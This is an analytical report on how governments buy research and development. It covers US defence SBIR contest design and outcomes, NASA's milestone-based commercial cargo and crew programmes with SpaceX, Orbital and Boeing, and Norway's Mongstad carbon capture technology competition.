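In Phase I, several firms study whether their ideas are feasible, using bench tests, computer simulations and rough prototypes. The Navy pays each of them about $80,000 for roughly six months of work, according to *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2018). About 40% of the firms go on to Phase II, where they typically receive around $1 million each to build and test prototypes over two years. Phase III is the purchase of the finished product. The SBIR programme does not fund it, so a purchasing office has to pay from its own budget. Few Navy contests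 reach Phase III, and in those that do, the Navy almost always buys from a single firm.

An agency may give the Phase III contract to the SBIR firm without a new competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs*. The winner of a European PCP has no such advantage. SBIR firms also have stronger rights over their results. They keep their patents, and under a 2019 Small Business Administration policy directive, an agency generally may not share their technical data with another company for 20 years after the award. A European buyer can bring in a second manufacturer, but the Navy would usually need the firm's agreement to do so. SBIR contracts are therefore more attractive to suppliers, but they leave the buyer more dependent on the winner.

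Congress authorises the programme for a few years at a time. The previous authorisation expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies could make no new awards for the next six months, according to Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*. The Senate passed a renewal on 3 March 2026, the House followed two weeks later, and President Trump signed it on 13 April. The programme is now authorised until 30 September 2031, according to SBA (2026). The renewal also covers Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), a smaller programme in which the firm must work with a university or another research institution.

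The new law is meant to help firms get from Phase II to a sale. Large agencies may now make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have won an SBIR award and can match the money in full from other sources. For a defence award, a senior purchasing official must also commit to including the technology in the department's multi-year budget plan.

### Writing and scoring a defence topic

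A topic describes a technology that an agency wants, and each topic is a separate competition. A technical specialist in one of the military services or defence agencies usually leads the drafting, with suggestions from soldiers and civilian staff, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). Some agencies also ask prime contractors, the large companies that hold the main weapons contracts, for ideas. Drafting takes two to four months. The offices that buy the Navy's ships, aircraft and vehicles develop more than 80% of its topics, which can be as specific as optimising the fan impeller that lifts the Navy's hovercraft.

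Reviewers judge proposals on technical merit, the quality of the team and the potential for sales to government or private customers. Price does not count as long as the bid stays under the maximum. Past performance counts for little, which is unusual in defence purchasing, and at least one part of the department removes firms' names before review. In the Air Force, at least three reviewers score each proposal, and the firms with the highest totals win contracts until the money runs out. The Army gives 35% of the weight to the technical approach and 25% to commercial potential.

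Other agencies rely more on the person who wrote the topic. In the Navy, that person sits on the review panel, which decides by consensus. At the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, that person is often the only reviewer. Such reviewers know the problem well, but they may favour proposals that resemble the solution they already had in mind.

### Comparing winners with firms that narrowly lost

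SBIR scores provide the comparison group that the European survey of PCP suppliers lacked. Firms just above and just below the award line are usually of similar quality, so if the winners do much better in later years, the award is a likely cause. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, fails if reviewers can push a favourite over the line. Howell and colleagues checked for this in the Air Force programme and found that 81% of applicants had at least one partial score that didn't match their result. Losing firms, for example, had often beaten some of the winners on technical merit, so a single reviewer would have found it hard to fix the outcome.

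In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell had earlier applied the method to Energy Department awards from 1983 to 2013. Phase I winners were nearly twice as likely to obtain venture capital as comparable firms that narrowly missed an award, according to a National Academies summary. Their patents also attracted more citations, and new entrants to the programme accounted for the gains. Howell concluded that the money helped because it paid for prototypes, and that investors were probably not just treating the award as a mark of quality.

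From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR topic side by side, which made it possible to test how the wording of a competition affects these results. Conventional topics named the technology wanted, such as a durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Open topics let a firm propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. The firm then used Phase I to show that the idea was feasible and to work with a part of the service that might buy it. Open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. Both kinds of topic went through the same review process, sometimes with the same reviewers.

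Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They followed the firms until January 2023 and estimated how much winning changed their chances of several outcomes:

| Later outcome | Effect of winning a conventional award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract outside SBIR | No significant effect | +11.4 percentage points |
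| Venture capital | No effect | About +12 points |
| Any patent | A fall, weakly significant | +8.9 points |
| Patent of above-median originality | No effect | +7 points |
| Further SBIR awards | A large rise, weakly significant | No effect |

The effect on defence contracts is large relative to the share of firms in the sample that obtained one, about 17%. The economists advise caution about its exact size because the estimate is imprecise. They also checked whether conventional projects needed longer to pay off or had lost good firms to the open competitions. Neither seems likely, because conventional awards between 2003 and 2016 also had no positive effect, except on winning more SBIR awards.

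The Phase I award seems to matter more than the larger Phase II award. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning Phase II, although the prospect of winning it may add to Phase I's value. Their explanation is that a start-up with an open award can show investors that a very large customer is interested.

Howell and colleagues treat a later defence contract as proof that the military adopted the firm's technology. Their data link a contract to a firm but not to a particular invention, so a winner may have sold something else. Aevum, one of their own examples, designs rockets that launch from drones. It won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September, when a three-month study begun in July would hardly have been finished. The other measures also favour open topics to some extent, because a firm that makes one part for one aircraft has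 little reason to seek venture capital. If it sells that part through a prime contractor, the sale does not count as a Defense Department contract. One of the four economists works for the Air Force, but the study uses the full ranking of winners and losers, which outsiders do not normally see.

### Did the wording matter, or the firms?

Nearly 10% of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with 2% of conventional applicants, and open-topic applicants were more likely to be in San Francisco, Boston or New York. If these firms were simply better at turning an award into a business, any agency could get the same results by recruiting them, however it wrote its topics.

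The economists adjusted for each firm's age, size and field of technology, which barely changed the results, and younger and smaller firms did not account for them. Among 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics before applying for an open one, an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points, while a conventional award had almost no effect. On the economists' most conservative assumptions, unseen differences between the applicants could explain about half of the gap between open and conventional awards in defence contracts and venture capital.

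Howell and colleagues compared conventional topics by measuring how much the proposals for each one differed, reasoning that a tightly worded topic attracts similar proposals. Among conventional topics since 2003, winners in the least specific third obtained more and better patents than winners in the other two thirds. Winning a highly specific topic reduced patenting. The effect on defence contracts was weaker, and there was no clear effect on venture capital. Even so, a buyer can gain something from loosening its topics without abandoning them.

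This may also explain why Energy Department awards did better than the Air Force's conventional ones. Energy topics cover whole fields, such as rare earth elements and critical minerals, or solar hardware and software. But about half of the Energy Department's winners in 2019 had won no awards in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department, so differences between the firms could also explain the gap.

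### What a narrow specification gains and loses

A narrow topic gives the supplier a customer. When a Navy purchasing office asks for a better impeller, it already has a hovercraft that needs one. Proposals under open topics often match no existing need. Smaller defence agencies told the National Academies that such projects struggle to find a buyer. These agencies also received more proposals than they could review, in fields where they had no experts. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, wanted "tailored" open topics that would limit the number and range of bids.

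Narrow topics also make results comparable. Firms that answer the same topic produce competing versions of the same thing, so the buyer can run the same tests on each and choose the best. An open competition might include a drone, a scheduling program and a new battery, which reviewers can score for general merit but cannot rank with a field test.

A buyer that specifies the topic loses access to ideas it did not know to ask for. A topic on silver paint will attract makers of coatings, and probably the ones who answered the last topic on coatings. A firm with a way to make the paint unnecessary has nowhere to send its proposal. Howell and colleagues think open topics worked because firms brought in technologies that the military had not known about or had not realised it could use.

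Open topics let firms choose the direction of research, which is a problem for a government that wants to steer a technology. Many applicants to open topics were adapting something they were already developing for private customers, and the gain in defence contracts was larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry (16.4 percentage points, against 9.4 for all firms in a comparable estimate). The Air Force got more new technology through open topics but had less say over what kind. Open calls are therefore poorly suited to a buyer that wants research the market would neglect, unless suppliers can also sell the results elsewhere.

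The evidence on less specific topics suggests a compromise, the functional specification that European buyers use. A topic could ask for a way to keep aircraft skin conductive for ten years at a given cost, and a firm could propose paint, film or a new alloy. There would still be a customer waiting for the result, and all proposals would face the same test. No single programme has compared this approach with both narrowly specified topics and fully open calls, so its advantage over open calls is inferred from patents.

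Without waiting for such a test, Congress in 2022 required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

### How many rivals, and how large a reward

A buyer also has to decide how many firms to keep in the contest and how much to pay the winner. *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2021) studies both questions with Navy SBIR data. The Navy runs its contests in much the same way each time, so there were no natural experiments to compare. Bhattacharya instead built a mathematical model of a contest, fitted it to the contracts the Navy had signed, and used it to simulate other designs.

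In the model, each firm first decides how hard to work in Phase I. More effort raises its chance of finding an idea of high value to the Navy. The most promising firms enter Phase II and choose how much to spend on development, and more spending tends to lower the cost of delivering the product. A firm succeeds if that cost turns out lower than the product's value. The Navy buys from at most one successful firm, and the two share the surplus, which is the value minus the cost. Suppose only one firm succeeds, and its device is worth $16 million to the Navy and costs $10 million to deliver. If the firm keeps half of the $6 million surplus, it receives a contract for $13 million.

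The Navy does not publish what products are worth to it or what they cost firms to make, but its contracts give clues to both. If the Navy pays $10 million for a product, the product must be worth more than that to the Navy and cost the firm less. A firm that expects a more valuable product will also spend more in Phase II, because it has more to gain. Bhattacharya's model combines these clues with the assumption that firms keep spending on research until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar, to estimate values, costs and the firm's share of the surplus.

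In theory, such a contest can produce too little research or too much. Firms spend too little if they keep only part of the value they create, and too much if they are mainly trying to take a contract from a rival, since the Navy gains little when one good device replaces another. In the Navy's case, firms kept about half of the surplus, according to a Microeconomic Insights summary of the study. The share was about two-thirds in Bhattacharya's 2018 draft, so the figure depends a good deal on the estimation method.

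The simulations suggest that the contests could create much more value, counting the product's worth to the Navy minus the costs of research and delivery:

| Change to the contest | Effect on total surplus |
|---|---|
| Firms keep 61% of the surplus | +11% |
| Phases I and II become one | +23% |
| More firms enter the later phases | +25% |
| Firms must share Phase I breakthroughs with rivals | +47% |
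| The most efficient design | Almost double |

Adding competing firms in the later phases helps because Phase II outcomes are much harder to predict than Phase I outcomes. When the Navy drops most of the firms after a feasibility study, it loses some that would have succeeded. A European PCP that eliminates firms after the design stage runs the same risk.

Of the simpler changes, sharing breakthroughs has the largest effect, because several firms can then develop the best idea. But it conflicts with SBIR's data rights, which are meant to keep a firm's results from its competitors. Firms that expected to give away their discoveries might put less effort into making them, so the buyer would have to reward the discoverer in some other way. In the most efficient design, firms would keep the whole surplus and pay fees to take part, which small companies could hardly afford.

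The Defense Department would lose from most of these changes because it pays for the extra research contracts, while the winning firm takes a large part of the gain. If the department cared only about its own return, it would leave firms 34% of the surplus and cut competition to about half its present level. A buyer with a fixed budget will therefore tend to invite fewer rivals and pay them less than would be best for the country. The real gap may be wider, since the model leaves out benefits to civilian users.

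These results come only from Navy contests, mostly for military equipment, and nobody has tried the alternative contest designs. They also take each contest's topic as given, so Bhattacharya's model can show how many firms should work on a better impeller, but not whether the Navy should have asked for something else.

### Firms that live on research contracts

Some firms, which critics call "SBIR mills", win SBIR awards year after year but seldom sell a product. The Defense Department gave Phase I awards to 5,542 firms between 2012 and 2023. More than half of them won only one, while 17 won more than 101 each, according to the National Academies. In any given year, between 8 and 19 firms had won over 50 Phase I awards in the preceding five years, and such firms took 13% of the department's Phase I awards over the whole period.

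Conventional topics seem to help some firms win awards repeatedly. A firm that learns how the Air Force writes and scores its topics has an advantage in the next round, and Howell and colleagues found that winning one conventional award made a firm more likely to win others. As the Air Force moved to open topics, the share of its Phase I awards that went to frequent winners fell from 12.7% to 6.4%, partly because open competitions result in many more awards.

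Congress has tried to solve the problem with performance targets, set in a 2022 law. A firm with more than 50 recent Phase I awards must win at least one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards. A firm with more than 50 Phase II awards over ten years must average $250,000 in private sales or investment per award, or $450,000 if it has more than 100. A firm that falls short faces a one-year limit on new awards.

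The National Academies committee that reviewed the programme thinks these limits do more harm than good. Frequent winners turned about 60% of their Phase I awards into Phase II awards between 2012 and 2018, compared with 45–50% for other firms. They were also more likely to obtain patents, private investment and ordinary defence contracts. Each employed an average of 44 lead researchers on SBIR projects, many of whom might not have applied alone. *New NASEM Study Shows Effectiveness of SBIR/STTR at DOD*, published by the SBTC, a trade group for small technology firms, highlights the review's finding that firms in the programme attract more than $4 in other defence funding for every SBIR dollar.

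Most of these figures compare firms rather than awards, so they cannot settle the argument. A firm with 60 awards has 60 chances to obtain a patent or a contract, so it should do better than a firm with one, even if each award achieves less. The committee's figure for progress from Phase I to Phase II does compare awards, but a Phase II award is more SBIR money, which critics say these firms are good at winning. The committee also argues that frequent winners are often in states with little venture capital. That is true of New Hampshire, where a single firm took 39% of the state's defence awards, but Massachusetts, which came second, includes one of the country's three main centres of venture capital.

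The committee's objection to the private-sales target is much stronger. Sales to the Defense Department do not count towards it, so a firm that developed a submarine part and sold it to the Navy for years could fail despite having done what the programme asks. Such a target pushes suppliers towards products with a civilian market and away from needs that only the government has. The committee recommends that Congress count federal money as well, and stop setting limits based on how many awards a firm has won.

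When Joni Ernst introduced the 2026 law in the Senate, she complained that the programme had long favoured a few large companies over truly small ones (Congressional Record, *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, 2026). From the 2027 fiscal year, the law requires each agency to cap the number of proposals a company may submit per topic, per call or overall. The cap will restrain any firm that submits dozens of proposals, even one whose products the Navy uses every day.

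## NASA's purchase of private cargo flights

An SBIR contract of $1 million can pay for a better fan impeller, but it is too small to develop a rocket. In 2005 NASA, the US space agency, needed rockets to carry food, spare parts and experiments to astronauts on the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million to help private companies develop a delivery service. Griffin had run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund, and wanted NASA to act like an investor, paying part of the cost and leaving the companies to find the rest.

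NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme ran from 2006 to 2013. The fullest account is Hackler's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014), a history that NASA published and that relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the programme or won its funding.

### Fixed payments for finished steps

NASA usually developed spacecraft under cost-plus contracts, in which the government covers a contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the government pays for delays. In the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) program, NASA and each company agreed at the start on a list of milestones with a fixed payment for each. NASA paid only after the company had completed a milestone, and the company bore any extra cost. SpaceX, then a four-year-old firm with fewer than 100 employees, had 22 milestones, including design reviews, engine tests, demonstration flights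 and proof that it had raised money from investors.

NASA wrote what European buyers would call a functional specification. A company offering to carry pressurised cargo, for example, had to show that it could deliver 8,400 kilograms a year, but it could choose the size of its vehicle, the number of flights and the launch site. Companies did not have to fly to the Space Station, but those that did had to meet its safety rules, which NASA condensed into a document of about 130 pages. All the winners chose the station because they hoped to sell flights to it later.

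The programme office never had more than 14 NASA employees. It called on over 100 engineers from across the agency to review designs and test data, but they could only give advice, except on safety. The last milestone was a delivery to the station.

### Not a purchase, in law

NASA used Space Act Agreements, which rest on a power in its 1958 founding law to enter into "other transactions". American agencies must use a procurement contract when their main purpose is to obtain goods or services for the government's direct benefit. NASA's lawyers argued that the main purpose of COTS was instead to stimulate a commercial market. Rocketplane Kistler, a company NASA had dropped from the programme, challenged the use of these agreements before the Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. The company argued that NASA was really buying research and development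 for itself, but the office sided with NASA in January 2008.

A European body that runs a pre-commercial procurement (PCP) openly buys research services, whereas NASA had to show that it was not buying anything and so had weaker rights. The companies kept their designs and most of their data. NASA got no general licence to use the results, could not have another manufacturer build the rockets, and had no call-back right. It could end an ordinary contract simply because it had changed its mind, but it could not end these agreements that way, which reassured investors.

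COTS was much closer to PCP in structure. NASA supported more than one supplier, paid in stages, shared the risk, and planned to buy the finished service through a separate competition. But each company followed its own list of milestones, and NASA would drop a company only if it failed to meet them, whereas PCP compares the suppliers after each stage and drops the weakest.

### Two winners, one failure and a replacement

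Twenty companies submitted 21 proposals by March 2006. NASA judged their technical plans, managers and finances but ignored their record on government contracts, which would have favoured large firms. It also hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, who advised that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its engineering.

SpaceX was the clear leader among the six finalists. For the second place, NASA had to choose between SpaceDev, which had the better business plan, and Rocketplane Kistler, which had the better rocket but weak finances. The selection council was evenly divided. The official in charge, Scott Horowitz, chose Rocketplane Kistler, partly because its agreement would include early funding milestones that would limit NASA's losses.

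Rocketplane Kistler had taken over a partly built reusable rocket from Kistler Aerospace, which went bankrupt in 2003 with debts of over $600 million. Rocketplane Kistler raised its first $40 million a month late. NASA then let the company combine its two remaining funding rounds into a single $500 million milestone, due in May 2007, and later extended the deadline to July. By then the company had found $300 million. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid the company $32.1 million of a possible $207 million.

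NASA used most of the unspent money, $170 million, to fund a replacement. It held a new competition within weeks, received 13 proposals, and in February 2008 chose Orbital Sciences, a satellite and rocket company founded in 1982. Boeing was the closest rival, but Orbital would control its own launch costs and could pay its share from its own funds. Because Orbital could fund its share itself, NASA set no funding milestones for the company.

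| | SpaceX | Orbital Sciences | Rocketplane Kistler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | $278 million | $170 million | $207 million |
| Added in 2011 | $118 million | $118 million | – |
| Paid by NASA | $396 million | $288 million | $32.1 million |
| Company's own spending | About $454 million | About $590 million | Not reported |
| Delivery to the station planned for | September 2009 | December 2010 | – |
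| Delivery to the station achieved | May 2012 | September 2013 | Never |

SpaceX first put its Dragon capsule into orbit and recovered it in December 2010. In May 2012 Dragon became the first commercial spacecraft to reach the International Space Station, with about 460 kilograms of cargo. Orbital tested its Antares rocket in April 2013, and its Cygnus capsule delivered about 700 kilograms that September. Both companies were almost three years late, but under the original agreements NASA did not have to pay for the delay.

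The limit on NASA's spending did not hold completely. By 2010 the government had cancelled the rocket it was developing as the Shuttle's successor, and the station depended on the two companies. Congress added $300 million to speed up their work and reduce the risk of failure. Some of it paid for tests, including a trial flight of Antares, that the companies had wanted from the start but the original budget could not cover. The money was tied to new milestones, so it was not simply a bailout, but a buyer that depends on its suppliers has trouble refusing them more money.

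### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

SpaceX developed a new rocket, Falcon 9, to launch Dragon. Hackler puts the cost at about $400 million, up to ten times less than NASA's estimate for a traditional project. The estimates come from a cost model based on past NASA and Air Force projects, and NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) lists four of them:

| Estimate | Assumed way of working | Cost in 2010 dollars |
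|---|---|---|
| First | Traditional NASA project | $3,977 million |
| First | More commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised | Cost-plus contract | $1,383 million |
| Revised | Fixed-price contract | $443 million |

The tenfold saving relies on NASA's first estimate of $3,977 million, which the agency replaced. After visiting SpaceX, its analysts learned that Falcon 9 reused more of the earlier Falcon 1 rocket, and more off-the-shelf parts, than they had assumed. They also corrected some of the weights. These changes cut the estimate for a cost-plus project by almost two-thirds, even though it now included two test vehicles instead of one. Falcon 9 cost between a quarter and a third of the revised estimate.

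The revised estimates still differ by $939 million. Slightly more than half of that comes from items the analysts left out of the fixed-price version: the contractor's fee ($104 million), programme support ($94 million) and a reserve for problems ($285 million). Most of the rest comes from settings in the model. The analysts assumed government oversight, changing requirements and a less efficient team for the cost-plus version, and no oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team for the fixed-price version. The model's results are therefore not evidence that a fixed price makes a team efficient.

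The actual cost is better evidence. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* puts Falcon 9 at just over $300 million and Dragon at about $300 million. SpaceX's total spending of $800 million, which also covered Falcon 1, several flights, launch sites and a factory, was well below the model's estimate of $1,383 million for Falcon 9 alone under a cost-plus contract. SpaceX credited its small workforce, few layers of management and in-house manufacturing. It reckoned that each dollar paid to a subcontractor bought only 20 to 33 cents' worth of work. NASA did not analyze the difference in detail.

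The Falcon 9 figures come from the project that succeeded, and private development is not always cheap. Kistler Aerospace, also a private company spending investors' money, ran up over $600 million in debt and still needed another $450 million to finish its rocket.

### A customer before the first flight

NASA had planned to buy cargo flights only after the companies had proved that they could make them, as a European buyer would after a PCP. In spring 2007 a NASA team calculated that this would leave the station short of supplies for 27 to 30 months after the Shuttle retired, because flights under a new contract would take so long to begin. NASA therefore held the competition for the flights early. On 23 December 2008, before SpaceX's Falcon 9 or Orbital's Antares had flown, it signed fixed-price contracts for 12 flights by SpaceX, worth $1.6 billion, and eight by Orbital, worth $1.9 billion.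 Each company was to carry 20 tonnes, at about $80,000 a kilogram for SpaceX and $95,000 for Orbital.

A simplified example shows why NASA's commitment to buy mattered to investors. Suppose a company must invest $450 million of its own, its rocket has a 60% chance of working, and flights for NASA would bring in $1 billion more than they cost to operate. If NASA is certain to buy, the expected return is $600 million, and the investment makes sense. If investors think NASA has only an even chance of buying, the expected return falls to $300 million, and they should refuse. An advance market commitment would give the same kind of assurance to any firm that met the criteria, but NASA gave it to two firms it had chosen.

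Rocketplane Kistler had sought investors without a guaranteed purchase from NASA. NASA staff went with the company to meetings in New York, where a NASA lawyer made clear that a COTS agreement did not guarantee later business. In April 2007 NASA extended its contract with the Russian space agency for $719 million, and that summer it indicated it would commit to only three commercial cargo flights. Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure mainly on the lack of a guaranteed purchase. Fourteen months after ending its agreement with the company, NASA ordered 20 flights from SpaceX and Orbital Sciences.

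The comparison is only suggestive, because Rocketplane Kistler had other problems. It had inherited a bankrupt project, it was looking for money as the American mortgage crisis began, and NASA would not let a Canadian pension fund take control of it. SpaceX and Orbital had also begun investing before the 2008 contracts. Elon Musk had already put his own money into SpaceX, and Orbital had started work on Antares in 2007, hoping to replace another rocket that the Air Force was giving up. The contracts gave both companies a reason to keep spending when costs rose and schedules slipped.

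The purchase also affected what the companies built. Orbital had agreed to demonstrate a module for unpressurised cargo, but NASA's order covered only pressurised cargo, so Orbital asked to demonstrate a pressurised module instead. SpaceX had earlier dropped plans for a smaller rocket and gone straight to Falcon 9 because of the station's needs. The PRACE supercomputer buyers, who had no large order to offer, had far less influence on their suppliers.

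Buying early also exposed NASA to the risk of paying for something that did not work. The agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), accepted that NASA had to fund some spacecraft before the demonstrations. But according to SpaceNews, it questioned the decision to pay for six of Orbital's before the company had flown one successfully. The OIG saw no problem with funding up to three missions at that stage. This suggests that other buyers could order enough to make the investment worthwhile and make the rest of the order depend on the tests.

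NASA's money and orders probably sped up SpaceX considerably. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without NASA the company would be "limping instead of running", though she said this for NASA's own history of the programme. SpaceX had begun work on Falcon before COTS and found military and commercial customers for Falcon 9. In 2014 Orbital still hoped to win more customers for Antares.

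### Carrying astronauts, with two suppliers

NASA next tried to buy transport for astronauts. It had depended on Russia for this since the Shuttle's last flight in 2011, and SpaceRef's *NASA IG Final Report* puts the price of 30 seats between 2012 and 2017 at $1.7 billion. By August 2013, NASA had spent $1.1 billion on development with Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada, according to NASA OIG. As of that November, it aimed to fly astronauts on commercial spacecraft within four years.

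In September 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts, worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and up to $2.6 billion with SpaceX. Both companies missed the 2017 target. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing followed in June 2024, but its Starliner capsule developed thruster faults and helium leaks, and NASA brought it back empty. Its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

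Both suppliers had a fixed price and a known customer, so neither factor can explain why Boeing was four years slower. SpaceX may have benefited from its existing cargo capsule, which COTS had helped to pay for. Boeing absorbed much of the cost of its delays, but NASA still had to wait.

With Boeing as its only supplier, NASA would have needed Russian seats for at least four more years. At the earlier rate of five seats a year, at $70 million each, they would have cost about $1.4 billion. This is less than the SpaceX contract, although that contract also paid for flights. The stronger argument for a second supplier is that NASA would otherwise have had no alternative to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If NASA had chosen only SpaceX, it would have received the same flights and saved most of the money it paid Boeing. But in 2014 Boeing looked like the safer choice because it had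 decades of experience in human spaceflight.

In the cargo programme, the second supplier mattered less at first, because SpaceX, NASA's first choice in 2006, succeeded. Having two suppliers then gave NASA less protection than it had hoped. NASA OIG (2016) reports that Orbital lost a cargo flight in October 2014 and SpaceX lost one in June 2015. Orbital had not yet resumed flights when SpaceX's rocket failed, so for several months neither American company could reach the station, which relied on Russian and Japanese cargo ships. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* reports that NASA chose three suppliers for the next round of cargo contracts, worth up to $14 billion.

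## Carbon capture in Norway

Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide (CO₂) from exhaust gas so that it can be stored in rock deep underground. Power stations and cement works do not need it for their own operations, whereas NASA needed cargo flights for its own space station. The equipment is expensive and uses a lot of heat, it does not improve the cement, and the benefit goes to everyone affected by climate change. *Annual Report 2013* from Gassnova, the state enterprise that manages Norway's work on carbon capture, states that using the technology would never be profitable as long as emitting CO₂ was almost free. Makers of AI safety tools may face a similar problem, because much of the harm their tools prevent would fall on people other than the customer.

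Gassnova later put the cost of capturing, shipping and storing CO₂ in Norway's first full project at about 1,280 kroner a tonne, according to CCS Norway's *Developing Longship*. Suppose a cement works could capture 400,000 tonnes a year and pays 500 kroner for each tonne it emits. Capture would save it 200 million kroner a year but cost 512 million, so emitting would be cheaper. Better technology narrows that gap, but at today's cost only a higher carbon price or a subsidy of 312 million kroner a year would close it.

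### What the state asked for at Mongstad

Mongstad, north of Bergen, has an oil refinery and a gas-fired heat and power plant. In October 2006 the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, received an emissions permit for the power plant and agreed with the state to plan carbon capture there. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg called the project Norway's "moon landing".

Gassnova and Statoil at first planned an ordinary tender. Bidders had to offer amine-based technology mature enough for construction to start in 2014, according to Equinor's *Prequalification of CO2 capture suppliers begins* (2010). Amines are chemicals that bind CO₂ when exhaust gas passes through them and release it when heated. In autumn 2010 Statoil warned that amines escaping from the plant could form nitrosamines and nitramines, some of which may cause cancer. The government then opened the project to other technologies, put a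 research competition ahead of the design work, and moved the investment decision to 2016.

Some officials doubted that the delay was necessary. According to Riksrevisjonen (2013), Norway's auditor general, the pollution regulator thought the risk was manageable and Gassnova's board wanted to keep to the original plan. By August 2011 new calculations pointed to much lower concentrations in the air, but Statoil still wanted evidence from the tests.

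The competition resembled a PCP. After an open international call, Statoil and Gassnova gave framework contracts to five suppliers in October 2011: Aker Clean Carbon, Alstom, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Siemens, and a joint venture of Huaneng-CERI and Powerspan. Each supplier first studied whether its technology would fit the site and wrote its own test plan. It then ran pilot tests and prepared a design for the full-scale plant. The buyers planned to choose a technology in the first half of 2014.

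Equinor's *Suppliers chosen for technology qualification at Mongstad CO2 Capture Project* (2011) lists the main requirements. Suppliers had to show that their technology could grow to full scale, run reliably, capture a large share of the CO₂ for the energy and money it used, and keep its emissions within set limits. These requirements were functional, and the five suppliers offered three different technologies. But the specification described one power plant, so suppliers also took a risk on that plant's future. Several firms could later bid for the detailed engineering work, so the suppliers could hope for a follow-on purchase, but they did not have the firm orders that NASA gave SpaceX and Orbital before their rockets flew.

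The state budgeted about 3 billion kroner for planning the full-scale plant, including 860 million (about €113 million at the time) for testing the technologies. The testing budget was over 12 times the budget of the PRACE supercomputer procurement. Statoil managed the project and hired the suppliers, and the state paid all of its costs, according to *EFTA Surveillance Authority Clears Support to Development Phase of Industrial CCS project* (2012). By the end of 2012, the state had spent 811 million kroner on planning and testing, of which at least 443 million went to Statoil.

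Riksrevisjonen criticised this arrangement. Statoil paid nothing for planning but would have to cover cost overruns once construction began, so a long and thorough planning phase reduced its risk at the state's expense. Statoil had 60 to 70 people on the project, while Gassnova had six to eight checking their work. The state thus left much of a public buyer's usual work, writing the requirements and judging the results, to a company that might not want the plant.

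### Testing on real exhaust gas

The state also needed somewhere to run the tests. Technology Centre Mongstad, which opened in 2012, takes exhaust gas from the power plant and the refinery. The state owned 75% of it, and Statoil, Shell and the South African company Sasol owned the rest. The government told parliament in 2009 that the centre would cost 4.2 billion kroner to build, but it cost 5.9 billion. The state had spent about 5 billion on it by the end of 2012, nearly six times the budget for testing the five suppliers' technologies.

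Two of the suppliers, Aker and Alstom, ran their tests at the centre. Aker tested an amine mixture called S21 there from October 2012 to April 2013. The plant ran for about 93% of the 26 weeks and captured about 90% of the CO₂, according to slides by Technology Centre Mongstad (2014).

In *Results from testing of Aker Solutions advanced amine solvents*, Gorset, Knudsen and colleagues (2014) compared S21 with monoethanolamine, a common amine used as the reference. S21 needed about 10% less heat, roughly 3.4 gigajoules per tonne of CO₂ captured against 3.8. The plant also lost only 0.5–0.6 kilograms of S21 per tonne, against 2.6 kilograms of monoethanolamine. With Aker's own emission controls, nitrosamine and nitramine levels were too low for the instruments to detect.

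All four of the paper's authors worked for Aker, and they concluded that the technology was "ready for full scale implementation". Their strongest evidence is the emissions results, because two outside firms, KEMA and Rambøll, took and analysed the samples. Aker had the lowest emissions of the four suppliers in that comparison. But it had an advantage, because it had helped to build the centre's amine plant and ran the test programme there for the first 15 months. Gassnova published the emissions only as ranges, so outsiders cannot rank the other three suppliers.

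Alstom used chilled ammonia instead of amines. Its plant captured a high share of the CO₂ with low emissions when it was running, but technical problems often shut it down. By the end of 2013 Gassnova considered several of the five technologies ready for a full-scale plant.

Better chemistry could do little to raise demand for capture. Using a tenth less heat saves about 0.1 megawatt-hours per tonne of CO2. If heat cost 500 kroner a megawatt-hour, that would save about 50 kroner a tonne, but capturing a tonne cost several hundred kroner more than emitting it. Aker had chosen S21 mainly for its low emissions, so another mixture might save more heat, but not enough to make capture cheaper than emitting.

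### The end of the full-scale plant

On 17 September 2013 Aker and Alstom presented their first year's results to more than 150 specialists at Mongstad. Riksrevisjonen's critical report carries the same date. Three days later the government cancelled the full-scale plant.

Gassnova says the main reason was uncertainty about the future of the refinery, and therefore of the power plant. The refinery already needed less heat than expected at times. Costs had also risen. In 2005 Statoil estimated that the capture plant would cost about 4.4 billion kroner, plus or minus 40%. By 2011 the government's rough estimate was 20–25 billion, which included transport and storage. Nobody had settled who would own the storage site or be responsible for leaks.

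At a parliamentary hearing in January 2014, Frederic Hauge, head of the environmental group Bellona, blamed "political incompetence" and said the technology already existed (Tveit 2014). The tests support his claim about the technology. But better political management would not have secured the refinery's future, and the state had chosen an unusually difficult site to build on. Engineers had to fit the capture plant around a working refinery, which nobody had done at that scale.

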